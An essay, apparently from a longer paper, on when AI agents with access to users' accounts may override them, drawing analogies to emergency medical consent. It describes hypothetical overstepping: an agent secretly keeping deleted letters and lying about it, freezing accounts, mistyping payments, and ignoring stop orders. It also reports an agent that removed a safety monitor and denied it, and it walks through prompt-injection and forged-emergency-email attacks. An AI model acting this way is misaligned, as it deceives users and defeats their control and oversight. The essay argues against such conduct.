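Losing money can do more harm than people expect. A retired person who loses their savings may also lose their home, and some victims of fraud never recover. If an agent learns that a payment will use up the user's insulin money, the danger is medical as well as financial. The agent should then treat it like any other danger to life, by urging the user to reconsider and telling them where to get help.

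An AI's emergency power to override decisions about money would have no natural limit, because nearly everyone puts money at risk in an ordinary week, while few people risk their lives. They back a friend's restaurant, bet on football, give to a church or leave a steady job. A doctor who presumes that an unconscious patient wants to live will usually be right, but there is no similar consensus about how much to give a church. Mill's point that only the person taking a risk can judge whether it is worth running applies especially to money.

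An agent can override a user less visibly by keeping data the user wanted destroyed. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a folder of letters from a former partner. The agent predicts that the user will regret it and quietly keeps a copy. This defeats the user's purpose, even though OpenAI recommended in 2025 that agents back things up before taking irreversible steps. If the agent reports that it has deleted the letters, it has also lied, and the copy may later turn up in a search or a data breach. The agent could instead explain that the deletion is permanent and offer to keep a copy for 30 days. In OpenAI's own example, an agent asked to delete old promotional emails suggests archiving them and checks whether the user agrees.

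### Nobody to take over

A doctor who treats an unconscious patient expects to hand the decision to someone else soon, and each handover gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. The patient may wake up, a relative may arrive, or the next shift may disagree. Ambulance crews consult a doctor by phone and take the patient to a hospital, where the staff examine the patient again.

An agent that freezes an account at one in the morning may have no colleague to consult and nobody to take over. OpenAI's 2025 rules could make this worse, because they require every scope to include a time limit, after which the agent stops work until the user agrees to a new scope. This is a good safeguard for ordinary tasks, but if the agent's time ran out at two, the account would stay frozen with nobody in charge of the freeze. The user might wake up to find that the rent had not been paid.

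Companies could solve part of the problem by employing people to take these cases. OpenAI already has staff who review conversations before it alerts a trusted contact, and many banks have fraud departments. But if someone is available to take over, the agent can refer the question to them before doing anything drastic, and only has to wait because the money stays where it is. The agent would also need the user's permission to show their finances to a stranger, since telling another person is one of the more serious steps.

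The lack of a colleague also affects what an agent should do when it is unsure. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when its most basic rules conflict. This would be dangerous advice for a doctor whose patient is bleeding and can't speak, but it suits an agent much better when the user is present, because inaction usually leaves the decision with the user.

### Overrides that need no force

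Vega needed a security guard and another physician to bring Catherine Shine back from the exit, and four restraints to hold her. Her sister could see all of this, and a jury could later hear about it. By contrast, the agent in Case 3 could freeze the user's savings with one request to the bank, using the login the user gave it for paying bills.

Physical force is ugly, but it makes the person using it hesitate. It usually requires help from others, who may object, and the victim knows what has happened. If an AI blocks a user's payment at night, however, the user may assume that the bank's website is broken.

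An override without force intrudes less on the user, so one could argue that it needs less justification. Nobody is likely to have nightmares about a frozen payment, as Catherine Shine did about her restraints. But the argument holds only if the user finds out about the override. Users who don't know about a freeze can't defend themselves by calling the bank, complaining or switching to another agent.

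Requiring agents to disclose every override would help, but it would depend on the agents' honesty. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. A user usually couldn't detect such a false denial. The bank or the software that runs the agent should therefore record each override and send the record directly to the user.

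The record also has to reach the user quickly. A patient who wakes up after unwanted treatment can refuse more of it that day. But if an agent blocks a payment in July and the user finds out only in September, the user may already have lost the flat the payment was meant to secure.

### Who has to justify the decision

A doctor who overrides a patient risks their career. The patient can sue, a licensing board can investigate, and in Massachusetts the doctor has to prove that the emergency exception applied. If Vega had not had to testify, people might never have found out that he kept Catherine Shine from learning her father's opinion.

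An agent has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. A court can't question it as it would a doctor. The user could ask for its reasons, but a model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what caused its action. Its developer can retrain it, which may protect the next user. But retraining is not a penalty, and the wronged user has no right to demand it.

Mary Schloendorff lost because she sued the hospital instead of the surgeons. If a court likewise treated an AI's decision as separate from the company that supplied the AI, the user would have nobody to sue. Courts have little reason to do that, because software is not an independent professional with a licence and an oath. But companies will have a strong incentive to argue that the model acted in a way they didn't intend or foresee.

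The best answer to the accountability objection is that a company makes a better defendant than a doctor. It has more money, it can change its product for everyone, and it may have a complete record of the conversation, which is more reliable than a doctor's memory. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting could sue without first finding a responsible individual at OpenAI.

This answer is strong when someone has died, because grieving families and governments have the motive and the lawyers to pursue a company. It is weaker when an agent wrongly holds up a $900 payment, because the user has neither. A single user may also struggle to get a full account of why an agent acted, because the company controls the records. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI would not give even the province the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats.

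If a missed emergency can bring a lawsuit over a death but a wrongful override costs at most a refund, companies are safest with agents that override too often, and this will influence how they design them. Doctors face some of the same pressure, but a patient treated without consent can sue for battery without proving injury. An AI that only handles data may never commit battery. To create a similar deterrent, a developer could promise users a fixed payment for each unjustified override.

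Users also can't hold a company to rules they don't understand. Askell and colleagues wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read, and warn that human readers may find parts of it less interesting. Yuval Shany objects to this in an article excerpted in University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He argues that if Anthropic thinks the document is inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that suits them better. This objection is especially strong for overrides. A user who lets an agent into their bank account should be able to learn when, if ever, it would act against their wishes, as easily as a patient can learn the law of consent from a leaflet in the waiting room.

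### One mistake in many places

Doctors differ in their judgment, as the wide range of hospitalisation rates in Allegheny County showed. Copies of one model differ much less, because they share the same training and internal settings. A model that has learned to treat gallows humour as a sign of suicidal intent will tend to do so with every user who jokes that way.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that 10,000 people refuse help in similar circumstances, and that each sees a different doctor with a 5% chance of wrongly overriding them. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, then:

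expected wrongful overrides = 0.05 × 10,000 = 500

standard deviation = √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22

The total will almost always fall between about 430 and 570. Suppose instead that all 10,000 people use one model, and that there is a 5% chance that its training has taught it the wrong response to this kind of refusal. The expected number of wrongful overrides is still 500, but there is a 95% chance that the model wrongly overrides nobody and a 5% chance that it wrongly overrides all 10,000.

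Neither extreme is realistic. A model's replies vary with the wording of a message, and doctors share mistakes when they share a rule, such as the 0.10 rule at Craig Miller's hospital. But a hospital's bad rule affects only its own patients, whereas a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users.

Uniformity also has advantages. The decision to hospitalise someone in Allegheny County depends partly on which doctor is available, and treating similar cases alike would be fairer. A company can also correct its model once for everyone, while a health authority could not quickly change the habits of 424 emergency doctors.

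A wrongful override can be corrected only after someone finds it, and wrongful overrides are hard to find. Users who never learn of an override won't complain about it. A user who was capable of deciding all along may still thank the AI out of politeness or doubt, and the company may count the case as a success. Before giving a model any power to override, a developer would need to test it on many refusals that deserve respect, as well as on emergencies.

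### Emergencies invented by a third party

Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as web pages, emails and shared documents, and attackers can hide instructions in it. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec describes a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward the results to a stranger. The agent should write the summary, point out the odd request and send nothing.

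The Model Spec's defence is to give authority to instructions from users and developers, but not to instructions inside a web page or a tool's output, unless someone with authority has told the model to follow them. OpenAI also warned its models against moral pressure, such as a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model acts. Mowshowitz reports that manipulation by third parties is one of three main categories of risk in the 2026 version of the Model Spec.

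An emergency exception would give attackers a way around that rule, because they could get the agent to act by making it believe a false claim instead of giving it an instruction. Suppose a thief posing as the user's bank emails that criminals have the user's password and will empty the account within ten minutes, and that the bank has opened a protected account, whose number is included. The email contains no order. But if the agent may move money without asking whenever a large loss is imminent, it now has a reason to transfer the savings and the thief's account number to send them to.

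An agent without such a power would read the same email and tell the user about it. Only the user can widen the agent's scope, however alarming the story it reads. This may be the strongest practical argument for OpenAI's refusal to make an exception for the user's best interests.

Hospitals treat unconscious patients even though people sometimes lie to doctors. A husband might falsely claim that his wife would want an operation, but he has to come to the hospital, he can deceive only one team at a time, and the doctors can examine her for evidence against his story. Someone trying to deceive AI agents can send a forged notice to a million inboxes, and can first test different wordings on a copy of the same model until one works.

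A developer could stop many attacks by requiring the agent to confirm the emergency independently, for instance by contacting the bank at an address it already knows. But an agent with time to wait for the bank's reply nearly always has time to message the user, and agency of necessity does not apply when the owner can be reached.

### Instructions to stop

When Georgette Malette's daughter told David Shulman to stop the transfusions, he continued because he thought he was saving her mother's life. An AI agent with the power to override its user might do the same. If it started to freeze an account and the user told it to stop, it might treat the instruction as one more unwise decision from a person in danger.

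A patient who says "stop" is withdrawing consent, but a user who says it to an AI agent may also be correcting a malfunction. The agent may have misread the situation, followed a forged email or acquired a goal that nobody intended, and in each case it could be wrong about the emergency without detecting the error. If it may ignore an order to stop whenever it is confident enough, the user can't stop it when it is confident but wrong, which is when the order is most needed.

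Both companies recognize this danger. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid models from aiming to evade shutdown, and require an agent that delegates work to make sure its helpers respect requests to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version adds that GPT must actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. Askell and colleagues rank this kind of safety above ethics in general. They do not want Claude to undermine human oversight even if it is confident in its reasoning, because training may have given it mistaken values that it can't detect.

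But Askell and colleagues also write that supporting oversight "doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say". They are concerned with people who have the proper authority to check an AI, and they leave room for Claude to refuse a user. Refusing makes sense when a user asks for help building something dangerous, but it fits poorly when a user tells the agent to stop, because the agent would be doing less. An ordinary user should have full authority over whether an agent keeps acting in the user's own accounts.

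Some sudden stops cause harm. If a user halts an agent halfway through moving files from one computer to another, some of the files may be on neither. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, agents should prepare for interruptions by making backups and recording what they have done. The agent can also explain in one sentence what will happen if it stops now, but it should stop if the user repeats the instruction.

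Stopping the agent doesn't have to stop a rescue that humans have already begun. Suppose the silent user in Case 1 regains consciousness, confused, and tells the AI to call off the ambulance. The AI should pass on what the user said and then send no further messages of its own. The ambulance service can then decide whether to continue, and the crew can assess the user's capacity when they arrive.

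### The case for letting an agent act

The restrictions on agents will sometimes let people die. For months, ChatGPT had information about Sophie Rottenberg's suicidal thoughts that her parents and therapist did not. An AI may also be the only witness to an overdose. A human bystander who did nothing because the situation fell outside an agreed scope would seem heartless, and a user's family may feel the same about a company whose software followed its rules and did not act.

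OpenAI's 2025 rule on scope looks harsh even when the user hasn't refused help. Suppose a user asks an agent to sort ten years of photographs and not to send any messages. An hour later the user types that they have terrible chest pain and can't stand up, then stops replying. The user gave the instruction about messages to avoid emailing a holiday picture by accident. Medical law would let a stranger call an ambulance, but an agent that followed the rule strictly could not, because nobody had authorised the call and the rule allows no exceptions.

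An agent could try to avoid that result by interpreting the instruction according to its purpose. OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and the user plainly did not mean to forbid a call for help. The messenger in Missouri reasoned similarly when he fetched a different doctor. But the 2025 rules also bar models from pursuing goals that the user's instructions neither state nor logically require. It would be safer to settle the question explicitly than to rely on a generous reading of the rules.

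Askell and colleagues note that rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Rules may also teach a model unintended lessons. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, and a model trained to ignore a dying user might learn a worse lesson.

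Anthropic names three circumstances in which firm rules are better than judgment: when mistakes are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, when there is reason to doubt the model's judgment, and when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Overriding a user who has refused meets all three. A wrong decision may send the police to someone's home or freeze their savings. The model can't examine the user or easily check the story. A fraudster could exploit any willingness to act on an alarming claim. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports a firm rule against overriding a capable user's refusal, even for a model that otherwise relies on judgment.

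The argument is weaker when the user has gone silent. There is no refusal to override, and an ambulance brings people who can examine the user and correct any mistake the agent has made. A developer could write a narrow exception for this case into the rules instead of leaving it to the model's discretion. For example, the agent may contact emergency services if the user has described a danger to life, has not refused help and does not answer a direct question within a few minutes. The exception would cover the user with chest pain. A forger could do little with it, because it depends on the user's own messages and leads only to a visit from an ambulance.

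Better models would remove some of the objections to a wider power to override users. A model that could see and hear the user might assess capacity as well as a good nurse, and with longer experience, developers might have evidence of how often it was wrong. But even a model with perfect judgment would still hold the user's passwords, and the user could not easily tell it apart from one that only seemed to have it. The problems of secrecy, accountability and control would need separate solutions.

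### Case 3 through the five steps

In Case 3, the user tells the agent at night to send their savings to someone the agent believes is a fraudster. Suppose the user is present, shows no sign of incapacity or of pressure from someone else, and has set no limits in advance. The table shows which of the five steps remain open to the agent.

| Step | Before the user answers the warning | After the user understands it and confirms |
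|---|---|---|
| Informing or urging | Open | Open, but repeating the same warning becomes harassment |
| Declining to help | Open | Open, if the agent is frank about it |
| Delaying or asking for confirmation | Open for as long as the warning and questions take | Closed |
| Telling another person | Only with the user's agreement | Only with the user's agreement |
| Acting against the instruction | Closed | Closed |

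The warning should give the agent's reasons, for example that the recipient's account is new or that the seller's website appeared last week. Specific facts are more persuasive than a general notice about fraud, and the user can correct them if they are wrong. OpenAI's 2025 rules compare the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the final decision.

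The law lets an agent decline to make the payment, but developers' policies may be stricter. The 2025 Model Spec told models never to refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it. An OpenAI agent that followed that text might have to make the payment once the user had confirmed, unless another rule forbade it. Askell and colleagues likewise remind Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. There is still a good argument for letting an agent decline here, because paying a fraudster rewards a crime and the user can make the payment through the bank's own app in a few minutes. But a developer who requires the agent to comply does not wrong the user.

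At first, a delay fits the developers' rules well. OpenAI told its models to ask for confirmation before a costly action if the user may have made a mistake. Once the user confirms, a possible mistake is no longer a reason to wait.

The agent needs the user's permission before it tells the bank's fraud department, and it can ask, "Would you like me to check this account with your bank first?" Many users would say yes. If the user says no, the agent should not report the payment behind their back, and OpenAI's policy on referring imminent physical threats to the police does not cover the loss of savings. The agent also need not help the user deceive the bank. If the bank's payment form has a question about whether somebody told the customer to make the transfer, the agent should answer truthfully or leave the question to the user, even if an honest answer causes the bank to stop the payment.

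Freezing the account, moving the savings somewhere safer, or lowering the transfer limit without the user's agreement would be an override. An agent could also deliberately mistype the account number, which would stop the payment as effectively as a freeze, and the user would probably blame the bank.
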